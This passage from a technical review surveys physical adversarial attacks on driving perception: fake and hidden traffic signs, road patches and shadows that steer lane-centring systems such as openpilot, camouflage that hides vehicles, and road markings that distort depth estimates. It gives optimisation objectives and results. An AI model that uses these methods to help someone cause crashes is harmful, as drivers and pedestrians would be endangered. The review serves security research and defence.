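where HA stands for hiding attack and AA for appearing attack.

If there are five ranges and five chances (m/n = 1), and each attack has a 50% success rate in each range, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and the appearing attack with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. Whenever the two attacks have equal success rates in each range, the appearing attack does at least as well, because it needs only one success while the hiding attack must succeed every time.

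The team then printed the three hiding attacks and measured them outdoors at distances from 0 to 30 metres, first on the detectors they were designed for and then on six others. They averaged the system-level rates over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and values of t up to one second.

| Attack | Weakest range | White-box, per frame | White-box, system level | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, system level |
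|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE had similar system-level success rates but failed at different distances. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but failed close up, while FTE worked at the start and end of the approach but failed in the middle. Weakness at one range of distances is enough to make a hiding attack fail, even when the attacker has the detector's parameters.

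The system-level formulas rank appearing attacks above hiding attacks, reversing the usual per-frame ranking. On SIB's own detector, its hiding attack had about three times the per-frame success rate of its appearing attack, but the appearing attack had the higher system-level rate, at 87.6% against 45.1%. On the six other detectors, the system-level rates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack. Because of memorisation, some refinements also add little to system-level success. Adding SIB's pattern within a pattern to an RP2 poster raised its average per-frame rate from below 70% to above 80%, but its system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

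### How far the results reach

Comparing 51.6% with 6.67% exaggerates the gap between research and practice, because the first figure counts frames on research detectors and the second counts whole encounters with cars. The table's last two columns give a fairer comparison. On the six research detectors, the three attacks averaged 39.1% per frame and 12.6% at the system level. The formulas alone therefore explain most of the drop, though not for Car 1.

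Each combination also had only three runs. An attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight. This could account for a few of the 28 failures, but not all of them.

The low speed matters more. For a detection distance of 30 metres, a storage time of one second and a hiding attack that succeeds 50% of the time at each chance, the formulas give a car at 35 mph about 1.9 chances to store the sign, and the attack succeeds 26% of the time. At 5 mph, the car has about 13 chances and the attack succeeds less than 0.01% of the time. The team drove slowly for safety, which gave the cars seven times as long to find each sign as at 35 mph. Some attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work at normal speeds, and the 6.67% is probably a low estimate for hiding attacks on the road.

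The formulas treat each chance as independent, but a sticker that fools the detector at 20 metres is more likely than usual to fool it at 15 metres in the same light. In the extreme case, a 50% attack would work either for the whole approach or not at all, so hiding and appearing would both succeed half the time. The cars' results were always three out of three or none, which looks more like this extreme case than like independent chances. The storage time is also uncertain, because the cars stored a sign after one second and the team didn't test anything shorter. If half a second is enough, the 26% in the example falls to 7%.

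The formulas also don't account for when detection happens. RP2 fails as a hiding attack mainly because the detector finds the stop sign in the last 15 metres or so, a distance a car at 30 mph covers in about 1.1 seconds. The sign would appear on the display, so the attack would count as a failure, even though the car might not have room to stop. Zhao and colleagues made the same point about their own attack, citing a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road. This objection doesn't apply to speed limits, which only take effect at the sign.

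Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it includes all five brands' sales, although they tested only four of the five models they listed, without revealing which. It also assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells. The study is still far broader than the single-car tests before it, and its main finding, that an attack's success on research detectors is a poor guide to its success on a particular car, doesn't depend on the estimate.

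### Pictures that a detector reads as signs

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, although their formulas suggest that appearing attacks are easier. Appearing attacks also have the practical advantage that the attacker can put the pattern on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) had already altered adverts and logos so that a model classified them as traffic signs, with reported success rates above 95%. Researchers have also continued to study attacks that alter real signs, such as the patches along a sign's edges in *The Outline of Deception* (2025).

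The posters that SIB and FTE produce look like coloured noise, which might make a passer-by suspicious. Newer attacks use text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that matches a written description. In 2024, Takami Sato and colleagues found that such a model could generate images that some detectors classified as stop signs even though they lacked the word "STOP". They didn't use a detector to guide the image generation, and the success rate was low.

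In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) added feedback from a sign detector to steer the diffusion model, in a method called DiffSign. It adjusts the model's starting noise and one of its text inputs rather than editing pixels directly, so the result is always an image the model could have generated. At each step, the model draws a picture from a description that replaces the features people recognise with something else, such as a ghost. The software transforms the picture, pastes it into a road scene and runs YOLO v5 on the result. It then passes an approximate gradient back through the diffusion model to adjust the noise and text input.

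The loss has two parts. The detection loss is

L_d = (1/k) · Σⱼ max(0, T − sⱼ)²

where sⱼ is the target sign's score in box j and T is the detector's threshold. With T = 0.25, a box that scores 0.15 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a box above the threshold adds nothing. FTE's loss keeps pushing the score up, but this one stops as soon as the detector reports the sign. The second part uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to keep the picture close to the replacement description.

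YOLO v5 misidentified the full method's pictures as stop signs in 82.2% of digital tests. The rate fell to 0.9% without the detection loss. Removing only the CLIP term raised it to 88.6%, but the pictures then often contained the word "STOP", which defeats the purpose.

Ma and colleagues also removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign. The table shows how often the detector and a group of 100 people still recognised a stop sign.

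| Feature removed | Detector | People |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

The detector depends most on shape and colour, while people depend most on the text, so an attacker can keep the red octagon and replace the word. More surprisingly, the detector still reported a stop sign in more than half of the tests in the last row, where the description mentioned none of a stop sign's usual features. The optimisation must have added other cues that the detector responds to.

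When printed and filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away, the pictures succeeded in 83.3% of frames. The fake 5 km/h sign succeeded in at least 96.6% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness, but the fake stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. DiffSign transferred much better than SIB, averaging 82.7% in digital tests on eight detectors, compared with 17.0% for SIB. SIB reached 98.6% on its own surrogate but no more than 20.4% on any other detector. Ma and colleagues say they don't know why generated pictures transfer so well. One possible reason is that the diffusion model limits the attack to patterns resembling real pictures, which makes it less able to exploit the quirks of a single detector.

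The team then tested two commercial cars from leading brands, one with a fake 5 km/h limit and the other with a fake "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each picture ten times, both with the picture straight ahead and with it off to the side, and cleared the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. This matches what the formulas predict for an attack with a high per-frame rate on a car that keeps detected signs in memory. These repeated runs are much stronger evidence than a single drive past a sign, but they cover only two cars in sunny weather.

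The claim that the pictures are inconspicuous is less convincing. Of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, so most people would not mistake them for signs. But only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. That is better than SIB's 12%, but most people still found the pictures odd.

A false sign on the display doesn't necessarily change how the car drives. In the commercial tests, a passenger in the back seat watched the screen, and the paper doesn't report that either car braked. Ma and colleagues tested driving in a simulator, where a car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten runs but never for the SIB poster. The simulated car detected the SIB poster only at short range, too late to affect its decision. One brief detection may be enough to put a false sign on a dashboard, but to make the car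 stop, an attacker also needs the detection to come early.

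## Altered road markings and lane keeping

Automated lane centring, a level 2 feature, steers a car continuously to keep it in the middle of its lane. Misreading the lane therefore affects the steering for as long as the error lasts, while a misread sign may affect only one decision.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical lane-keeping system. A network finds the lane lines in the camera image. The software then plots a path midway between the left and right lines, computes the steering needed to follow it, and sends the steering command to the car, limiting how fast the steering angle can change. openpilot computes the steering by model predictive control, which plans a short stretch of steering within the car's limits, applies the beginning of the plan, and plans again from the next image.

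### Four ways to detect a lane line

Lane lines are long, narrow, nearly straight and brighter than the road around them, and they run in the direction of travel. Engineers can build some of these facts into a detector or let the network learn them all. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) divides detectors into four families and tests one example of each.

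| Family | Example | What the network outputs | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | SCNN | For every pixel, whether it lies on a line | 96.5% |
| Row-wise classification | UltraFast | For each row of the image, where the line crosses it | 95.9% |
| Curve fitting | PolyLaneNet | The coefficients of a curve | 88.6% |
| Anchor-based | LaneATT | Preset straight lines, with a sideways correction at each height | 95.6% |

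A segmentation network can output a line of any shape, even one that no real lane would have. The Tesla Model S that Keen Lab studied used one. Row-wise detectors save computation by assuming that a line crosses each row of the image only once. Curve fitting needs so little computation that openpilot could run it on a device like a smartphone, but it tends to predict straight lines because most lines in the training data are straight. Anchor-based detectors start from straight lines, which may make them prone to mistaking other straight marks for lane lines.

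### Why fooling one image is not enough

openpilot's lane network processes 20 images a second. In the cars that Sato and colleagues modelled, the steering angle can change by at most 1.25° between one image and the next. Even if an altered image makes the software ask for a 90° turn, a car at 45 mph moves only about 0.3 mm sideways before the next image arrives.

The shift grows quickly if the attack keeps working. Each further image can add another 1.25° of steering, and the car is already pointing slightly the wrong way. If the tyres follow the steering exactly, the total shift after n images is about

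0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + n²)

That is 12 cm after ten images (half a second) and 86 cm after twenty (one second). An attacker therefore has to fool most of the images over roughly a second.

The camera's images depend on the attack itself, because each steering error changes the next view. A perturbation computed for a car in the middle of the lane may stop working once the car has moved. Averaging over random positions, as in expectation over transformation, helps only partly, because it also optimizes for views the car will never encounter.

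The attacker also needs a gradient of the steering with respect to the image. The controller computes the steering by solving an optimisation problem with limits, so the attacker can't simply apply the chain rule. For example, if the steering is already changing as fast as the limits allow, a small change to the image has no effect on it, and the gradient is zero. The losses used against classifiers and detectors don't help either, because a lane attack has to change the shape of a line rather than a score.

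### The dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues addressed both problems with a perturbation that looks like dirt on a road repair. They assumed the attacker owns the same lane-centring system as the victim, knows exactly how it works, and can record a drive along the target road.

The patch is designed to look like dirt to drivers. It starts as plain asphalt grey, and the attacker may only brighten pixels, without adding colour. Wherever the patch covers a lane line, the attacker redraws the line on top in its original position. The stains must stay darker than the real lines, and in the main tests only half of the patch's pixels could change. The redrawn lines make the attack harder because they keep the correct lane visible to both the driver and the network, so the pattern has to outweigh them.

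#### Generating the later frames

Computing a patch takes many rounds of adjustment, and nobody could drive the road again after each one. Sato and colleagues instead generated the images from a single recorded drive without a patch:

1. Convert each recorded frame into a view from above and add the current patch at a fixed place on the road.
2. Run the lane-centring software on the first frame to get its steering decision.
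3. Use a model of the vehicle's motion to predict the car's position and heading at the next frame.
4. Shift and rotate the next recorded frame to match, convert it back to the driver's view, and run the software again.
5. Continue to the last frame, then adjust the patch and start again.

The motion model treats the car as a bicycle with one front wheel and one rear wheel. In a short time Δt, the heading ψ and the sideways position y change by

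Δψ = (v/L) · tan φ · Δt and Δy = v · sin ψ · Δt

where v is the speed, φ the angle of the front wheel and L the distance between the wheels. Shifting a recorded frame leaves gaps at its edges, but the network uses only the central part of the image, which stays complete.

#### Bending the path

To avoid differentiating the controller, Sato and colleagues attacked the path that it follows. In slightly simplified notation, they minimised

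−Σₜ Σ_d ρ′ₜ(d) + λ‖Δ‖

Here ρₜ(d) is how far the planned path at frame t lies towards the attacker's chosen side at point d along the road, and ρ′ₜ(d) is its slope there. The inner sum is 0 for a straight path and 1 for a path that moves 5 cm sideways per metre forward at each of 20 points. The controller is designed to follow the path, so bending the path changes the steering. The second term limits Δ, the total brightening of the patch, and a larger λ gives a fainter pattern.

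In each round, the attacker computes the gradient of this objective for every frame and keeps only the part that falls on the patch. The attacker converts these gradients to the view from above and averages them, giving more weight to frames in which the patch covers a larger area. The attacker then updates the patch with this average and adjusts any pixels that break the dirt rules so that they comply. The gradient is not computed through the controller or the motion model, which only determine the images used in the next round. The attacker repeats these steps until the simulated car leaves its lane.

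### Eighty recorded scenarios

The main test used 40 ten-second clips from California, half on highways and half on local roads. Each clip had one attack to the left and one to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. These distances take a car from the middle of a typical lane to its edge.

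With the faintest patches, the attack succeeded in 78 of 80 scenarios (97.5%) and took 0.903 seconds on average when it succeeded. With two brighter settings, it succeeded every time, in about 0.89 seconds.

The limit of 2.5 seconds comes from a California driver handbook, which gives it as an average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. At 65 mph, a car covers 26 metres in the 0.903 seconds the attack took and 73 metres in 2.5 seconds, so an average driver would react long after the car had reached the line. The limit favours the attacker, since Jing and colleagues, whose Tesla experiments come later in this section, cite a shorter reaction time of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events, but even that is longer than the attack took. Neither figure describes a driver who already has both hands on the wheel and feels it turn, and a car that has reached the line has not yet crashed.

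In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% chose to take over driving before the patch had any effect, even for the brightest pattern.

Sato and colleagues also tested how much the generated frames contributed. For comparison, they computed a patch from a single frame, using the same path-bending objective averaged over random positions and angles. With the longest patches, this version succeeded in 50% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the full method. With the shortest, it never succeeded, while the full method succeeded in 66%. Since both versions used the same objective, this is good evidence that an attacker needs to model how the car will move.

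The attack was white-box, but across three openpilot lane models with different designs, patches computed on one model also worked on the others 63% of the time on average.

### Simulator, printed road and real car

In the 80 scenarios, software added the patch to recorded images. Three further tests each made a different part of the attack more realistic.

The first was a driving simulator, where openpilot drove a car towards a patch beside a concrete barrier in one scene and beside an oncoming truck in the other. The car made ten runs from each of 18 starting positions in each scene, and crashed in all 360. When it started off-centre, it correctly steered back towards the middle of the lane before following the bent path. The patch was about twice as long as the longest one in the recorded scenarios.

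To test a printed patch with a real camera, the team built a paper road at 1:12 scale and pointed openpilot's camera device at it. Without the patch, the software output a steering angle of 0.9° to the right. With the patch, the angle was 24.5° to the left, close to the digital prediction of 23.4°. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, the brightest of which matched an overcast midday rather than direct sun. The camera stayed on a tripod, so the steering decisions did not change its view.

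The third test used a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot installed, driven at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The team fed the car a false lane-detection output recorded in the simulator instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false output and in none of the ten without it.

The Camry's other safety features gave little protection. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. However, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), which also studied patch attacks on openpilot, emphasised that emergency braking could prevent sideways accidents if it has independent sensors.

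Each test covers only part of the attack, though together they cover most of it. The team never drove a car over a full-size patch because openpilot would not engage below 28 mph and they had no private test track.

### Small marks that create a lane

The dirty road patch makes existing lanes appear bent to the system. An attacker can also make the system detect a lane where there is none, as Keen Lab did with stickers at an intersection. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), some of them from Keen Lab, automated the search for such marks, again on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software.

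As in the wiper attack, they searched by inserting altered images and reading the network's output. Each candidate mark was a bright strip described by its size, position, angle and brightness in the real world, which made it easy to reproduce on a road. They gave it the score

S = V_lane / V_mark

where V_lane adds up the network's confidence over all the pixels of the false lane, and V_mark adds up the extra brightness over all the pixels of the mark. A faint mark that produces a confident lane scores highest. Particle swarm optimisation, the method Keen Lab used on the wipers, found the best marks of the five search methods they tried.

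The search found marks that produced a false lane in all five scenes tested, although the marks had to be more visible on dirty ground than on clean ground. White stickers on a real surface also produced a false lane, in both bright and dim light. Jing and colleagues conclude that the detector was too sensitive, since it detected a line from such weak evidence.

At a crossroads, where the real lines stop, the stickers led the car 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane at about 40 km/h with Autosteer on. Jing and colleagues say this took 0.918 seconds, too short for a driver to react, but they calculated that time from the car's speed rather than measuring it. Moving 5.1 metres sideways that quickly from a straight course would take an acceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The swerve must therefore have lasted longer, giving the driver more time to react,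 though perhaps still not enough.

Sato and colleagues object that lane centring isn't designed for roads without lines. They tested a stronger version of the attack on roads with lines by drawing complete false lane lines. The false lines diverted openpilot in 2.5% of scenarios when confined to the area of the shortest patch, and in 54% when confined to the area of the longest. The objection makes the Tesla result weaker evidence about ordinary lane keeping, but it offers drivers less reassurance because the Tesla kept steering after the lines had stopped.

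### Accuracy and safe driving

Whether false lines work on a marked road also depends on the detector. Sato and Chen attacked four detectors with a white-box dirty patch, a black-box version of the patch that estimated gradients from queries, and a drawn line found by black-box search. They measured accuracy on one set of road images, then connected each detector to openpilot's steering software and simulated 40 attacks on highway drives.

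In the table, accuracy is the share of lane-line points that the detector places within 20 pixels of their correct position. The last three columns show how often the simulated car moved at least 0.735 metres towards the attacker's chosen side within 2.5 seconds.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, white-box patch | Driving failures, no attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
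|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

Of the four lane detectors, LaneATT was the most accurate on unaltered images, but a car using it was the easiest to force out of its lane, while PolyLaneNet was the least accurate and the hardest to mislead. A drawn line was more effective than the black-box patch against all four detectors, although it needs no gradient and little skill.

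Accuracy is a poor measure here because it ignores how the steering software uses the detected lines. If both detected lines run parallel to the real ones but 25 pixels too far out, they score zero, even though the path between them is still correct. A line that is right at most heights in the image but bends sharply near the car can score well and still send the car out of its lane. Errors close to the car affect steering more than distant ones, but the measure counts them equally.

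PolyLaneNet's lead may not hold on roads with more curves. Sato and Chen point out that its bias towards straight lines helps on highways, which are mostly straight. Another reason for caution is that three of the simulated systems left their lane on a fifth or more of highway drives even without an attack. A product that did this would be unusable, so these three were much worse than anything on sale.

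Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, proposed evaluating lane detectors by the car's greatest distance from the lane centre during a second of closed-loop simulation. Without an attack, the average was within about 0.2 metres for all four detectors. With a white-box patch, it was 0.38 metres for PolyLaneNet, 0.48 for SCNN, 0.58 for UltraFast and 0.72 for LaneATT.

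The paper's main statistical claim is mistaken, however. On unaltered drives, accuracy and deviation had correlations of −0.57 to −0.65. Since a smaller deviation is better, this means that more accurate detections went with better driving, but Sato and Chen took it as a sign that the two measures conflict. The results under attack support their argument better, because the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.08 and accuracy barely predicted how far the car would stray.

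The ranking also changed after Sato and Chen trained the detectors further on roads from the same collection as the test drives. PolyLaneNet's deviation under attack rose from 0.38 to 0.54 metres, slightly worse than SCNN's 0.52, while LaneATT remained the worst at 0.71. The evidence against relying on accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one family of detector.

Closed-loop simulation is slow, so the researchers also designed a faster measure. It takes the steering from a single image, then assumes the car steers by the true lane centre, and records how far the car strays. When the detectors were under attack, this measure correlated with the full simulation at 0.93 or higher for every detector, so a developer could check robustness during training without simulating whole drives.

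### Newer detectors and closed-loop tests

Many researchers still evaluate attacks by detection accuracy. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of driving tests, attacks a newer lane detector called CLRNet with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, but reports only the detector's accuracy. *AD$^2$* (2026) says closed-loop evaluation is still rare in research on attacks against driving systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, because attacks that cause more than 70% misdetection can have no effect on a complete system.

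Lane detectors can also fail without an attacker. In *LanEvil* (2024), openpilot drove in a simulator on roads with damage, tyre marks and other misleading features. Road damage made the car drift more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of frames. The simulator probably explains some of this drift, since a real car that strayed so often on damaged roads would be undriveable. A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), also covers lane perception.

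*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) reports the most complete physical test. Sunlight shining through openings in a roadside canopy makes bright stripes in the canopy's shadow, and a detector can mistake these stripes for lane lines. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, chose the stripes' shape using three newer detectors: CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. In simulated drives with openpilot, the car left its correct course in up to 100% of runs.

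The team then used the shadows on a real car fitted with a Comma 3X, an aftermarket device that runs openpilot. The car left its lane and hit a barrier. Unlike the Camry test, this experiment covered every step from the pattern on the road to the collision. In a simulated drive, 83.6% of participants didn't notice the stripes. Tracking lane lines from frame to frame blocked 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes, many more than blurring or compressing the images did.

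### What remains untested on production cars

None of the studies cited here made a current factory-fitted system leave a marked lane by altering the road. The Tesla ran 2018 software and swerved where the lines had stopped. The Camry and the car with the Comma 3X both used an aftermarket system. None of these studies measured a success rate over repeated runs on current cars from several makers, as Wang and colleagues did for traffic signs. Current systems may resist these attacks better, particularly if they check the detected lane against a map or other sensors, but people outside the manufacturers can't tell without such tests.

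## Hiding obstacles and falsifying distance

A car that misreads a sign or a lane line may still avoid a crash if it detects the obstacles around it. An attacker can also hide an obstacle or make the car misjudge its distance. A wrong distance can be as dangerous as a missed detection. If the software places a stationary lorry 30 metres away when it is 12 metres away, the car will detect the lorry but brake too late.

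### Patches that hide people

A patch that hides people has to work despite differences in build, clothing and posture, whereas stop signs all look nearly the same. In 2019, engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium published a printable patch that hid its wearer from a detector, according to the World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019).

Patches of this kind use an objective similar to the one for hiding signs. Software pastes the patch onto people in many photographs xᵢ, and the attacker minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

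E_{xᵢ} [ maxⱼ Pⱼ(xᵢ, δ) ] + λ·NPS(δ) + μ·TV(δ)

Here Pⱼ is the detector's confidence in box j, and the other two terms are the printability and smoothness penalties described earlier. As with signs, every box over the person has to fall below the threshold, so at each step the attack lowers the score of whichever box scores highest. The patch covers only part of the body, but a detector bases each score on a large area of the image, so strong features in the patch can outweigh those of the head and legs.

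Several companies now sell clothing based on this idea. A reviewer for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* wore garments from two brands and walked past a consumer surveillance camera undetected. This informal test by one person with one camera is weak evidence about cars, which usually record a pedestrian in many frames and at changing distances. Clothing bought to avoid surveillance might still make the wearer harder for a car to detect. Because the wearer would be the person in danger, this seems more likely to happen by accident than as an attack.

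### Covering a whole vehicle

A flat patch on the back of a car works only from some directions. From 60 degrees to one side, it appears half as wide as from straight behind, and from 90 degrees it disappears. Zheng and colleagues therefore covered a vehicle's entire surface with a computed texture, known as adversarial camouflage (*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, 2024).

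Computing camouflage for a car is harder than computing a sticker for a sign. Because a sign is flat, the positions of its four corners in an image determine where every other point on it appears. A car's surface is curved, and only part of it is visible from any one viewpoint. The attacker therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the car, usually a mesh of small triangles, and a flat image that holds the texture. A map assigns each triangle to its own piece of the texture image.

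A differentiable renderer then draws the car from a chosen viewpoint and also records how each pixel in the drawing depends on the texture. If x_p is a pixel in the drawing and c_u is the colour at point u on the texture, the gradient for that point is

∂J/∂c_u = Σ_p w_{pu} · ∂J/∂x_p

where w_{pu} is the share of pixel p's colour that comes from point u. The detector supplies ∂J/∂x_p through ordinary backpropagation, and the renderer supplies the weights. If a door is out of sight, all its weights are zero and that view provides no information about how to paint it. The attacker therefore adds up gradients from many viewpoints, as Athalye and colleagues did for their printed turtle.

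A real car also reflects its surroundings and casts shadows on itself, which a simple renderer ignores. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers dealt with this. FCA, an early method from 2022, could not model complex interactions between the car and its environment. The later methods DTA, ACTIVE, RAUCA and CNCA added effects such as shadows and fog. All five used driving simulators to generate images of the car, and all targeted detectors that process one camera image at a time. Each texture fits only one shape of car, so the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for a different shape.

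#### The car and the Flock camera

A widely reported test in 2026 targeted a surveillance camera instead of a driving system. Flock Safety sells number-plate readers to American police forces and communities, and its software also records a vehicle's make, colour and other visible details. In August, the security researcher Bill Swearingen said that a Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his computer-generated patterns had driven past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference without the software classifying it as a car. TechSpot quoted him as saying, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* pointed out that this was a single test and that nobody had yet released the video.

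The video released in September showed a weaker result. Donut Media, the motoring channel that had helped wrap the car, filmed the tests, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) described them. The camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

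Even this result doesn't show that the pattern was responsible. Detectors probably recognise cars partly by their windows, which plain vinyl would also have hidden. Carscoops mentions no test with a plain wrap. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech report on the August claim, adds that Swearingen's project had tested its patterns on eleven vision models and acknowledged that no pattern reliably fooled all of them.

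### Several cameras and one map

Many newer driving systems combine the images from all their cameras into a bird's-eye view instead of detecting cars separately in each image. This view is a grid that represents the ground around the vehicle from above, and each cell holds a list of numbers describing what the cameras recorded at that place. Later parts of the system use the grid to detect objects, mark out the road or plan a path, so an attack on the grid can affect all of these tasks.

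The five earlier camouflages had little effect on BEVFormer, a bird's-eye-view model that uses six cameras. Lyu and colleagues applied them to a simulated Audi and measured average precision, which combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are wrong (1 is perfect). BEVFormer scored 0.618 on the car in normal paint and between 0.559 and 0.593 on the camouflaged versions.

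Lyu and colleagues instead computed a texture that makes the car's part of the grid look like empty ground. They rendered the car into all six camera views at once, with the correct position and angle in each. They then generated the same scenes without the car and compared the two grids. In simplified form, their loss is

L = mean over cells near the car of | B_car − B_empty |

where B_car and B_empty are the numbers in the grid with and without the car. A second term keeps the texture smooth. The attacker can make this comparison only in a simulator, because a real street never looks exactly the same twice, but the finished texture doesn't depend on the simulator.

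Limiting the loss to cells near the car was essential. The table shows BEVFormer's average precision when the loss targeted different parts of the model.

| Target of the loss | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.618 |
| Final detection scores | 0.564 |
| Features from the camera images | 0.392 |
| Features in the detection stage | 0.471 |
| The whole grid | 0.612 |
| The grid near the car | 0.191 |

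The car occupies only about 3% of the grid, so irrelevant changes elsewhere dominate the gradient when the loss covers the whole grid. The second row is also a fairer test of the new loss than the comparison with earlier camouflages, because Lyu and colleagues used those as published, without adapting them to BEVFormer. When they optimised the texture for detection scores, as earlier methods do, it was about as weak as those methods, so most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of target.

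For the physical test, the team covered a full-size Audi with the printed texture and photographed it with six cameras from various distances and angles. BEVFormer missed 49.6% of the camouflaged cars that it had detected in normal paint, compared with 30.0% for the strongest earlier method, CNCA. Three other models that the team had not used to compute the texture missed 51.2% on average. One is a smaller version of BEVFormer. The other two build the grid with a different method, and they missed 64.4% and 42.1%. Attacking the kind of representation that these models share apparently helps the texture work on models it was not computed for.

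However, "missed" here includes cars that were detected but poorly located. A detection counted only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was at least half of their combined area. A box of the right size placed more than a third of a car's length too far forward fails this test, although it would still indicate to a driving system that a car was there. The rates also count individual sets of images rather than encounters, and no vehicle acted on the detections.

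Lyu and colleagues also trained the models further on 500 simulated images of the camouflaged car. BEVFormer's average precision on the camouflage rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its normal level. But they tested the model on the same texture they had used for training, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new one.

### Distance from one camera

A single image doesn't determine how far away an object is. If a camera has a focal length of f pixels, an object of height H at distance Z appears

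h = fH/Z

pixels tall. With f = 1,000, a car 1.5 metres tall at 20 metres and a van 2.25 metres tall at 30 metres both appear 75 pixels tall. Models that estimate depth from one camera have to resolve this ambiguity with features they learned in training. An attacker who discovers which features they use can change those instead of the object.

Earlier attacks put a patch on the obstacle itself. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Beware of Road Markings*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, first asked which parts of the image the models depend on. They chose eight depth models, three of them convolutional and five based on transformers, all with driving scenes in their training data. For a chosen region of the image, such as a car, they averaged the predicted depth over the region and computed its gradient with respect to every pixel in the image:

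S = ⅓ · Σ_{red, green, blue} | ∂(mean depth of the region) / ∂x |

The result is called a saliency map. A high value at a pixel means that a small change there has a large effect on the region's estimated distance.

In all eight models, high values appeared consistently on the road near the object rather than on the object itself, even when the chosen region didn't touch the road. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models use the road as a ruler. Its edges converge with distance, which shows the scene's perspective, and its roughly constant width helps to show how large other objects are.

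Another possible explanation is that the models judge distance from the point where an object touches the road. On flat ground, an object at distance Z meets the road f·c/Z pixels below the horizon, where c is the height of the camera. For a camera 1.5 metres up with f = 1,000, that is 125 pixels for an object 12 metres away and 50 pixels for one 30 metres away. A model that uses this cue has to find the boundary between object and road, so it would also be sensitive to the road just below the object. Liu and colleagues found that a gap between the patch and the obstacle weakened the attack on two of the three models they tested, which fits this explanation, but had little effect on the third. No direct test has confirmed either explanation.

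Saliency maps show only the effect of very small changes, so Liu and colleagues checked the finding with patches on one model, Monodepth2. They placed patches of similar size on the road, above the obstacle and beside it, and measured the relative increase in the estimated distance. A value of 1 means the estimate doubled.

| Obstacle | Patch above | Patch beside | Patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
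| Pedestrian | 0.27 | 0.21 | 2.43 |
| Car | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.87 |
| Roadblock | 0.51 | 0.43 | 3.16 |

The road patch had at least four times the effect of the others. This test is better evidence than the saliency maps alone because it changed the scene itself, but it covered only one of the eight models.

#### From the finding to the attack

A patch on the road can affect whatever appears in front of it, whereas a patch on an obstacle moves with the obstacle. To compute one, Liu and colleagues pasted a patch onto the road in a driving image, added a random car, pedestrian or roadblock, and ran the depth model. Their main loss, slightly simplified, is

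L = −β · D_low − D_high

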